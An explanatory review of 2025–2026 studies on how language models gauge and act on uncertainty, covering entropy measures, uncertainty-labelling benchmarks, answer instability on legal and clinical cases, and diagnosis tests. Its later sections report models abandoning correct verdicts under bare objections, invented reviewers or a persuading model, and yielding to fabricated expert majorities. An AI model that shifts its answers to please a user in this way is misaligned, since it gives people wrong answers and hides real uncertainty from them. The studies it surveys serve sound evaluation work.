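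A direct test would keep the subject the same and vary only how conclusive the evidence is. Researchers could write several hundred pairs of case files about the same patients or crimes, with one file in each pair containing a finding that settles the question and the other a finding that leaves it open. They would vary the wording so that no particular term revealed which kind of file it was, then check that a word-frequency classifier did little better than chance at telling them apart. If a direction in the hidden states still separated the two kinds of file, including files about diseases and crimes not used to find it, that would be much better evidence of an internal signal for judgement calls. Steering could then show whether the signal affects the answer, for instance whether strengthening it makes the model name two possible diagnoses instead of one.

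## Whether a model can tell why it is uncertain

An assistant that could detect its own doubt perfectly would still need to know the cause to respond well. If it lacks a fact, it should search for it. If an X-ray fits two diseases, it should suggest another test or name both. If a question is ambiguous, it should ask what the person means. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" depends on whether the person means the 1967 film or the 2016 one.

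The snake question and the X-ray both involve data uncertainty, but the person asking about the snake knows which film they mean, while nobody yet knows which disease the patient has. Most experiments on the sources of uncertainty use ambiguous or incomplete questions, which are easier to write and mark than cases where nobody yet knows the answer. Their results therefore apply only partly to judgement calls.

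### Three ways to measure doubt

The uncertainty measure that takes the least compute uses the token probabilities of a single answer. Their product, p, is the probability of the whole answer, and the uncertainty score is −log p. The score is 0 when the model puts all its probability on that answer, and it rises as p falls.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" shouldn't count as disagreement, so a measure called *semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning first. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes, a model gives five answers, and a second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The score is then

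H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) includes an example from a very small Qwen model, whose five answers to a multiple-choice question were D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so H is 1.922 bits. The correct answer was B. The token probabilities had given no warning, because the model put almost all of its probability on D when it answered once. A model that certain of D should almost never produce A, B or C under the same settings, so the two figures presumably come from different ones. Scores of this kind depend on how researchers draw the samples.

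The third approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right.

Agreement among samples has a basic limitation as a guide to the source of doubt. Imagine asking a model each of these questions ten times:

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chaired the council in 1931? | 5 Harris, 5 Lowe | 1 bit | The model lacks a recorded fact |
| What does this X-ray show? | 5 pneumonia, 5 heart failure | 1 bit | The image fits both |
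| Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | 5 Royalists, 5 Parliamentarians | 1 bit | Both answers are right |
| What is the capital of France? | 10 Paris | 0 bits | The record settles it |
| Who was Jack the Ripper? | 10 for the same suspect | 0 bits | Nobody knows |

The council, the X-ray and the civil war get the same score, although the right response is a search for the first, another test for the second and nothing for the third. Paris and the Ripper also get the same score. Sampling a thousand answers would measure the proportions more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the cases, because the answers don't contain the information needed to do so.

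Agreement among a model's answers doesn't show that they are true, either. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that used the hidden states. The models had picked up the misconceptions from people and repeated them consistently.

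Some methods reword a question in several ways and compare the answers to try to isolate uncertainty that comes from the question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that this can fail because two rewordings with the same meaning may get different answers when the model doesn't know the fact, and two with different meanings may happen to get the same answer. It proposes comparing the interpretations instead of the answers.

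### One question written three ways

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how much the source of doubt affects these measures. They started with questions that have several correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one in three ways, and human annotators checked the results. One version had a single right answer, another accepted any one of several, and the last left out information needed to answer it. A set might be "Which side did Oliver Cromwell fight for in the English Civil War?", "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" and "Which side did he fight for?". The dataset has 539 triplets, or 1,617 questions.

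The study compared 16 measures of uncertainty on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A useful measure should give bad answers higher uncertainty than good ones. To test this, the study discarded the most uncertain answers step by step, up to 75% of the total, and tracked the quality of the rest. In the table, 1 means the measure did as well as a perfect ranking and 0 means it did no better than discarding at random. On questions with missing information, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

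| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Number of different meanings among samples | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures did best when gaps in the model's knowledge were the only source of doubt. The measure that scored highest in that case combines token probabilities with similarity in meaning, and its score fell from 0.644 to 0.392 on questions with several right answers.

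Uncertainty scores are too high for questions with several right answers. If a model splits its probability evenly among N equally good answers, its score is log N. A model asked for a desert animal might give eight suitable animals a probability of 12.5% each. Its score would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits, although all eight answers are right. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) likewise criticizes semantic entropy for conflating diversity with uncertainty.

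Ambiguous questions make the uncertainty scores too low. The models usually settled on one reading without mentioning it and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong. Moving the cutoff can't correct both errors, because a cutoff high enough to accept the desert animals will also accept more answers to ambiguous questions.

The performance of stated confidence varied most between models. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions with several right answers, it still did well for GPT-4.1 but dropped sharply for Llama 3.3 70B. On the set with ambiguous questions, however, it was the best measure for Llama 3.3 70B. Goloburda and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, so these scores are weak evidence about the assistants that now do.

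Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate the sources of uncertainty by adding a hint to the prompt. Given "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model might split its probability between Sweden and Norway. The researchers put a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", before the same prompt and checked whether the model copied the answer. It should copy if only one answer can be right. If the prompt is "Sweden has beautiful", a hint of "Sweden has beautiful landscapes" leaves "lakes" as good a continuation as before, so the model has less reason to copy. They classed a small LLaMA model's uncertainty as missing knowledge wherever a larger one was nearly certain. The hint test identified those cases with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for the small model's entropy alone. The test failed on Pythia, another family of open models, which tended to copy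 the hint in either case.

This test would probably misclassify a judgement call, such as who committed an unsolved murder, even with a model that copies selectively. The murder has one culprit, just as Vänern is in one country, so the model might copy a suspect's name from the hint. The test would then class the question as a missing fact.

### Asking the model for the reason

A more direct approach is to ask the model why it can't answer. *Beyond “I Don’t Know”* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called UA-Bench, with 3,505 questions from six existing datasets. Three of the datasets supply answerable questions that are hard without outside help. These are 165 questions from GAIA and 1,000 from MuSiQue, which normally need a web search or database, and 674 olympiad maths problems. The other 1,666 questions have no definite answer. They include school and competition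 maths problems with a necessary figure removed, and questions such as what people born deaf hear when they think.

The models had no search or other tools. They had to reason step by step and then give either an answer or one of two labels, "Data Uncertain" or "Model Uncertain". "Model Uncertain" was the right label for any answerable question that the model failed to answer correctly. Since that depends on the model, the researchers did not decide in advance which questions should get this label.

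Ren and colleagues tested 18 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. The table gives accuracy on answerable questions and the F1 score for each label, as percentages. The models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Data label | Model label | Reasoning: accuracy | Data label | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
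| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, extended reasoning | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model on both kinds of question, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were much better at identifying why they failed, so the two abilities are evidently different. Low accuracy can also reflect caution. GPT-5 mini got about a fifth of the GAIA questions right when it had to answer, but when it was allowed to say "I don't know", it did so 92% of the time.

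Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at recognising flawed questions and worse at recognising their own limits. The scores for flawed questions are less impressive than they look, because a model could get an F1 of 67% by labelling everything "Data Uncertain". It would catch every unanswerable question, for a recall of 1. The formula gives unanswerable questions and failed answerable ones equal weight, so its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5. Gemini's 72% on knowledge questions is not far above that. (A score below 67% isn't necessarily worse, because a model that uses the label rarely but correctly also scores low.) Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 80% for both labels on the reasoning questions, which a model could not do by giving every question the same label.

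Extended reasoning lowered the "Model Uncertain" score on maths in all five pairs of Qwen models, from 84.8% to zero in the largest pair. That pair's reasoning version solved 80% of the 674 problems and didn't attribute any of its roughly 135 failures to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads a model to treat problems as solvable. On knowledge questions, the score improved in three of the five pairs.

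In individual examples, some models mistook missing information for a limit of their own ability. One problem compares how much chocolate two people make but never gives an amount for either. Models introduced symbols for the missing values, then reported that they couldn't work them out. Models also made the opposite error. When asked about a joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008, models without the answer called the question vague or unverifiable, although the edit history settles it. An assistant that makes this second mistake would ask the user to clarify a clear question when it should run a search.

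Training reduced the problem. Ren and colleagues rewrote maths problems to make some too hard and others incomplete, then rewarded two Qwen models for correct answers and correct labels. Qwen3-4B's "Model Uncertain" score rose from 23.3% to 53.5% on reasoning questions and from 7.6% to 20.7% on knowledge questions, which it hadn't trained on. Ordinary training on answerable problems alone made the same model worse at spotting incomplete ones, lowering its "Data Uncertain" score on reasoning questions from 68.6% to 21.4%.

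UA-Bench treats the two labels as mutually exclusive, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters for judgement calls because they often involve both kinds of uncertainty.

### Adding evidence one piece at a time

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested something closer to a judgement call by keeping the question fixed and changing the evidence. They used real emergency admissions from the MIMIC hospital records, asking the model to choose among four abdominal diseases. They also used diagnostic questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam. They divided each case into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests, and showed the model different combinations of these. A third set of questions, from MuSiQue, required facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs.

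For each combination, the model answered ten times, and the share of correct answers was its success rate. In a separate prompt, it had to choose before answering between A (answer now) and S (seek more information). Its confidence was

c = P(A) / (P(A) + P(S))

where P(A) and P(S) are the probabilities it gave to the two letters. Li and colleagues call the confidence *evidence-state calibrated* if it matches the success rate and changes by the same amount when the evidence changes.

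The SuffiCE study tested Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models. Before training, the models' confidence tended to depend more on the amount of evidence than on its relevance. Some MuSiQue questions require a chain of facts, such as where the wife of a film's director was born. One paragraph names the director, the next names his wife and the last gives her birthplace. With only the first two paragraphs, which leave out the birthplace, average confidence was 0.71 and the success rate was 0.06. After training on the success rates (the SuffiCE method), confidence in the same situation was 0.16.

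One MedQA case concerns a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile and has passed no stool since birth. The answer is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks the nerve cells that move its contents along. An X-ray shows that something is blocking the bowel, but other conditions could do that. A biopsy that finds no nerve cells confirms the diagnosis. These are the figures for Qwen3.5-9B:

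| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The success rates average 0.60, so a constant confidence of 60% would be right on average but wouldn't help in deciding whether to order the biopsy. The mean squared gap between confidence and success over the five rows is about 0.25 before training, 0.11 for a constant 60% and 0.02 after training.

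This is a favourable example. Li and colleagues also measured the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success when they added evidence. For Kimi K2.6, training raised this correlation from 0.32 to 0.47 on the hospital cases and from 0.41 to 0.47 on MedQA. When Kimi stated a probability, the correlation was 0.25 on the hospital cases and 0.37 on MedQA.

The method estimates whether the model is likely to be right but doesn't identify why it might be wrong. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is thin or that the model can't interpret it. Comparing success rates across combinations of evidence helps to separate these causes. In the Hirschsprung case, adding the biopsy raised the success rate from 0.40 to 1.00, so the model had the necessary knowledge but lacked a finding. If the rate had stayed at 0.40 with the full file, the problem would more likely have been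 the model. This comparison requires a known answer, which a doctor doesn't have for a new patient.

A model doesn't seem to need special access to its own knowledge to make this estimate. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on Kimi's success rates without showing it any of Kimi's answers. It predicted Kimi's success at least as well, by Brier score, as Kimi itself did after the same training. Much of what looks like self-knowledge here may be an ability to recognise which questions are hard and which findings decide them.

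### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

An assistant may detect the source of its doubt and still not act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models detect ambiguity and whether they act on it, using 1,000 real search questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of them ambiguous. They tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, the model judged whether a question was ambiguous. In another, it responded to the question, and a separate model checked whether the response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

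Most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, but when asked to answer them, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, though on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

The gap is probably smaller than those percentages suggest. Most models did noticeably worse on unambiguous questions, often calling them ambiguous too. A model that labelled a random 70% of all questions ambiguous would "recognise" about 70% of the ambiguous ones without being able to tell the two kinds apart. In the answering condition, models were also instructed to answer, which discourages asking. But neither point explains why clarifying questions were so rare, and Goloburda and colleagues also found rates near zero on their triplets.

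Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie think the models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. This is a concern for assistants that search the web before replying, because a search may find good sources for one reading of the question and obscure the other reading. Su and Cardie also suspect that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful, but did not test this.

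Asking for clarification isn't always the right response to an ambiguous question. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?* that a model may have information about only one of the *Jungle Book* films. A question about *The Jungle Book* is still ambiguous, but the model can offer only one answer. They therefore distinguish the ambiguity in the question from the part of it that a particular model can act on.

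The CircleClar method prompts a model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?", and then answers that question repeatedly. CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If more than one answer remains, the assistant has reason to ask what the user meant, and if none remains, it has reason to decline to answer. CircleClar was the best method at recovering the set of valid answers in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

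A false answer that the model gives consistently could also pass this check. The check has a different problem when evidence is thin. The question "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" only spells out what the user may already have meant. To make "What does this X-ray show?" equally specific, the model would have to add a finding that nobody has yet obtained, such as a positive sputum culture.

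## Whether facts and verdicts hold when the question is repeated or disputed

If a model handled lookups and judgement calls in the same way, repeating the question or disputing the answer should change both kinds of answer about equally often. Anyone can test this in a chat window, without access to hidden states or token probabilities. The results are harder to interpret, because a model may change its answer in response to new evidence, which is reasonable, or only because the user keeps insisting, which is not.

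### Asking the same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models which party should win in 500 hard cases that had split three-judge US federal appeals panels two to one. Each case was rewritten as a short question with the facts, the best arguments for each side and changed names. Each model received the identical text 20 times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make it choose the most likely token every time. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers favoured a different party from the others.

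| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that can't run at temperature 0, changed sides on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and all three models produced both yes and no answers across repeated runs. A lawyer who asked only once would have seen one defensible answer and no sign that the question was open.

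Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stability isn't evidence of better judgement, even though it makes the model look best in the table. Claude named the same party 20 times out of 20 on 447 questions, and its overall total implies that it agreed with the court on between 48% and 59% of those. Three judges had disagreed in each of these cases, and repeating the question to Claude would usually not have revealed their disagreement.

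Instability also depended heavily on the model. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The overlap should have been larger if instability came mainly from how evenly balanced a case was. The dataset contains no legal lookups, such as the time limit for an appeal, so it can't show whether the models would have answered those more consistently.

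*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's verdicts hold when the question is repeated, provided the case is clear. In its experiment, a language model repeatedly judged which of two chatbots had given the better reply, and the verdicts that never changed were those where one chatbot plainly won. Rerunning the whole test moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, so a steady overall score can hide changes in individual verdicts.

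A reversal alone doesn't show that a question was a judgement call, because weak models are unstable even when a task has a definite answer. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 50 simulated hospital tasks, five times each. The models could order tests and medication, and the correct action for each task was the same in every run. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of them the difference was clinical, such as a different dose. At a temperature close to 0, it placed orders in 21 tasks, with no clinical differences.

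The chance of seeing a reversal also depends on the number of repeats. If a model picks the same party 95% of the time, the chance of at least one reversal is 23% in five runs and 64% in twenty. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task disagree, which doesn't automatically rise with more runs. In this example, that rate would be 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

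### Repeated questions on newer models

The 2026 studies show that some variation remains, but they use different tasks, so they can't show whether current models would be more consistent on the 500 court cases. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label 30 points in ten contracts, with three repeats under each of four conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash's repeated labels differed in 6 of 90 cases under one condition and in 9 of 90 under another. It labelled 21 of the 30 points correctly in all twelve responses.

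A model can give different answers about the same document when the question calls for judgement. Deciding what counts as a separate legal issue in a tax judgment, for example, is partly a matter of opinion. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the issues in tax judgments twice, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, and the two lists matched with an F1 of 78.3%. The model's agreement with human experts was in the same range, from 72.7% to 83.6%.

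*ALLMTS* (2026) tested ways of deciding how urgently patients need care, using 50 written scenarios with ten runs each. A language model with web search changed its answer between runs on 13 scenarios. A system that carried out the steps of a chosen triage guideline was right on all ten runs for 47 scenarios. When the model read the guideline as a whole, it was nearly as consistent but was right on all ten runs for only 43. Written steps can apparently turn part of a judgement call into a series of smaller checks.

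Repeating a question in the same words is also a narrow test of consistency. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that a model can become more consistent across identical calls while becoming less consistent across rewordings. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Google's small Gemma 2 model chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical exam questions.

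### Five psychiatrists who agree

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people match the length of a line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. His subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8% of these trials, according to *The power of social influence*, and 44 close replications averaged 25%.

Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025), in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, adapted the experiment to GPT-4o in September 2024. They gave it three tasks with progressively less certain answers: picking the circle most like a target, identifying a brain tumour on a scan, and saying whether a child's drawing of a house suggested depression, ADHD or no disorder. Each question had three options.

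In the pressure conditions, the user claimed to be in a room with five other people (described as doctors for the scan and psychiatrists for the drawing) and passed on their answers one at a time before GPT-4o gave its own. Either all five answers were wrong or only one was right. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination, 90 in all, each in a new chat.

| Task | Right with no pressure | Right when all five were wrong | Right when four were wrong |
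|---|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Brain tumour | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Child's drawing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity grew with diagnostic uncertainty. The drop on the drawing is large, but the rest of the trend is weak. When all five other people were wrong, the circle and tumour results differed by only one answer, and when four were wrong, there was less conformity on the tumour task than on the circle task. The tasks also differed in much more than certainty, including the kind of picture and the claimed expertise of the other people.

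The right answer was option A in all three tasks, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100% without pressure. GPT-4o's perfect baseline is therefore poor evidence that it could read the drawing. GPT-4o also never answered before seeing the others' answers, so the trial measures how they influence its first answer, not whether it abandons an answer it has already given.

Giving way on the drawing may even have been reasonable, since a good reasoner would also give way more on uncertain questions. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the drawing indicates depression rather than no disorder (odds of 19 to 1), and that each psychiatrist is right 70% of the time and judges independently. If five say "no disorder", the likelihood ratio against depression is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69. The posterior odds are then 19 to 69, so the probability of depression falls to 22% and the model should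 switch. If it were 99.99% sure about a circle, five equally reliable opinions to the contrary would lower its confidence only to about 99.3%.

The same calculation makes the results in the last column of the table harder to defend. If one psychiatrist says "depression" and four say "no disorder", the probability of depression is still about 60%, but GPT-4o abandoned that diagnosis in all ten trials. Switching could still be correct if GPT-4o was initially less confident, or the psychiatrists more accurate, than the calculation assumes. The experiment measured neither. Its "right" answers also came from expert consensus, so a contrary consensus is relevant evidence.

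Shoval and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and warn that GPT-4o's results may not apply to other models. The trial tested only one version of GPT-4o, using the ordinary chat interface, and OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

### Disputing the answer afterwards

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tests nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged whether, for example, a text was toxic, unsafe or written by an AI, and then faced objections to their verdicts. The researchers chose items that models were likely to be uncertain about.

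Repeating the question, adding random characters to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. A single objection changed an average of 32% of verdicts for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's consistency on repeated questions did not reliably predict how it would respond to objections. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine models when questions were repeated, yet it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained objections.

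The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The persuader was another language model that adapted its arguments to each reply.

| Task | Mild doubt | Three invented reviewers disagree | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text toxic? | 18.8% | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| Is the exchange unsafe? | 28.0% | 29.0% | 69.7% |
| Did an AI write the text? | 41.2% | 70.7% | 77.4% |

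Verdicts on who wrote a text changed most under pressure. These were judgement calls because the models had to infer the author from the writing, although the researchers had a record of who it was. This result is consistent with the idea that verdicts are easier to change when the evidence is thinner. Disagreement among the nine models before any pressure was also the best predictor, among those that needed little computation, of which verdicts would change. Neither result shows whether verdicts changed because the evidence was inconclusive or because the models are bad at recognising AI writing.

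Models can also change their answers about recorded facts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* cites a 2026 study by Sokol and colleagues in which models eventually abandoned even basic factual commitments during hostile conversations. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" a single time lowered accuracy by 5% to 25%.

Where a correct label existed, the Meta researchers counted a change towards it as corrective and a change away from it as corrupting. When pressure changed answers, the net effect was almost always corrupting. This harms users, but a model that is usually right also has more right answers to lose. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 verdicts right and any objection makes it change 30% of its answers at random. It will lose 24 right answers and fix 6 wrong ones, so its accuracy will fall to 62%. A model that changed 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong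 ones would lose 8 and fix 12, ending at 84%. Comparing how often right and wrong answers change shows whether objections expose errors or only make the model give way.

### When the user states a false belief

Models can also resist a user who hasn't disputed anything. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues used a dataset called KaBLE to test whether models can separate what a person believes from what is true, and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They took 1,000 statements on ten subjects, half true and half altered to be false, and used each in 13 tasks, making 13,000 questions (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*).

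In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes even if the statement is false, so this is a very simple lookup from the prompt. GPT-4o got 98.2% right when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often corrected the false statement instead of confirming that the user believed it.

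According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a study of 24 models found that newer ones, starting with GPT-4o in May 2024, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. The figure for older models was 38.6%. Even the newer models are now well behind current ones, so these figures may not hold for today's assistants.

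Dolan reports that the newer models recognised 95% of false beliefs attributed to someone else, such as Mary, but only 62.6% of the user's own. They could therefore handle false beliefs in principle. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an earlier version of the study, found a similar gap. The researchers suspect that training for factual accuracy makes models correct the user, but the gap alone isn't enough to confirm this. Asking "Do I really believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%, though "really" arguably invites the user to reconsider.

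GPT-4o, which was tested in both experiments, often wouldn't accept that a user held a false belief about a recorded fact, but it always gave way to the psychiatrists about the drawing. This contrast is consistent with GPT-4o defending facts more firmly than verdicts but doesn't establish it, because the model also gave way on half of the circles, and acknowledging a belief is a different task from resisting a majority. KaBLE includes no beliefs about open questions, such as "I believe my brother did it", so it can't settle the question.

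### Telling evidence from insistence

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used doctors to judge whether a change in a model's advice was justified. Its researchers rewrote patients' cases and asked both doctors and models whether each patient should be seen, or should have a test or referral. They kept only the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. On those cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by 12.5 points on whether the patient should be seen and by 19.5 on tests and referrals. Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16.3 and 15.6 points respectively. A stable majority rules out many legitimate reasons for changing the advice, though it doesn't fully prove that nothing relevant changed, since a unanimous panel could have become a narrow majority.

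Tests that dispute a model's answer should also control for how much evidence the objection provides. Mild doubt provides almost none, so a model has little reason to change its verdict. A report that three reviewers disagree would be a good reason to reconsider if it were true, and a model often can't tell when a user has made it up. Tests should therefore score yielding to mild doubt differently from yielding to invented reviewers, even when both lead to the same wrong answer.

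A fuller test would start with a mix of right and wrong answers to both lookups and judgement calls. After each answer, the researchers would send one of several replies of similar length and tone. If the model diagnosed pneumonia, for example, the reply might be bare insistence ("I'm certain that's wrong"), a relevant new finding (a second scan showing clear lungs), or an irrelevant finding presented as if it mattered (the patient's shoe size). Some replies would support the model's answer, to detect a model that simply follows the latest message. The model would state a probability before and after each reply, because a count of reversals would miss a sensible drop in confidence, such as from 90% to 70%, that doesn't change the verdict.

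## Diagnosing a patient from a written case

A diagnosis develops in stages, each with a different mix of lookup and judgement. Suppose a 52-year-old woman tells a doctor that she has been short of breath since yesterday. Any medical textbook lists the possible causes, including asthma, pneumonia, heart failure, a heart attack and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Her complaint fits all of them, so deciding which to take seriously and which to rule out first is a judgement call.

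The doctor then learns that she had a knee replacement three weeks ago, that one of her calves is swollen and that breathing in hurts. The doctor can look up in a textbook that all three point towards a clot, but not how likely a clot is in this woman. If one in ten breathless patients of her age has a clot, and her findings are six times as likely with a clot as without one, the odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. That is too low for a diagnosis but high enough for a CT scan of the arteries in her lungs. If the radiologist then reports a clot, the diagnosis is close to a lookup, because the answer is in her file.

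| Stage | On record | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint | What can cause breathlessness | Which causes to take seriously in this woman |
| History and examination | Which diseases a swollen calf can point to | How far it raises the chance of a clot |
| Choice of test | What a CT scan can detect | Whether a 40% chance justifies the scan |
| Final diagnosis | The radiologist's report of a clot | Very little |
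| Treatment | The standard dose of a blood thinner | Whether she can safely take it so soon after surgery |

A model given only the finished case file can name the right disease mostly from recall. The early stages of a case, while the file is still incomplete, are a better test of judgement.

### Why an 80% failure rate is not a misdiagnosis rate

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 practice cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. For each case, the models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, in roughly that order, along with some other questions. They received more findings at each stage even if their earlier answers were wrong. Each model went through every case three times, giving 258 responses per run, for a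 total of 16,254 across all models. The oldest models included Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, and the newest included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which now have successors.

Every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions and fewer than 40% of the final diagnosis questions. The abstract, which Science-Based Medicine quotes, gives failure rates of 90% to 100% for differential diagnosis and 9% to 39% for final diagnosis.

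Each question in this study asked for all the options that applied, and a model passed only if it chose every right option and no wrong one. A model that named five of six plausible diseases failed, just like a model that named none.

Some reports described this as misdiagnosis. Rai (2026) wrote in the *Business Standard* that chatbots had misdiagnosed over 80% of early cases, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026) made the same mistake. A misdiagnosis is a wrong conclusion about what the patient has, so the failure rate on final diagnosis is the closer measure. HealthDay (2026) reported both failure rates correctly. The press release, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, overstates the models' accuracy. It claims that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than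 90% of the time, but failure rates of 9% to 39% imply success rates of 61% to 91%.

All-or-nothing marking can produce very high failure rates from fairly good answers. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model decides correctly about each one 85% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the model fails about 80% of the time. If a final diagnosis question requires only one decision, the same accuracy gives a failure rate of 15%. This difference in format could account for much of the gap between the two stages.

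Some of the gap is probably real, though. Rao and colleagues also used an accuracy measure that evidently gives partial credit, since overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. On that measure, the models scored 8 points lower on differential diagnosis than on questions about tests, and 13 points higher on final diagnosis than on those same questions. They were therefore about 21 points worse at differential diagnosis, when the case is still open, than at final diagnosis, when it is nearly settled. That gap is much smaller than the one in failure rates.

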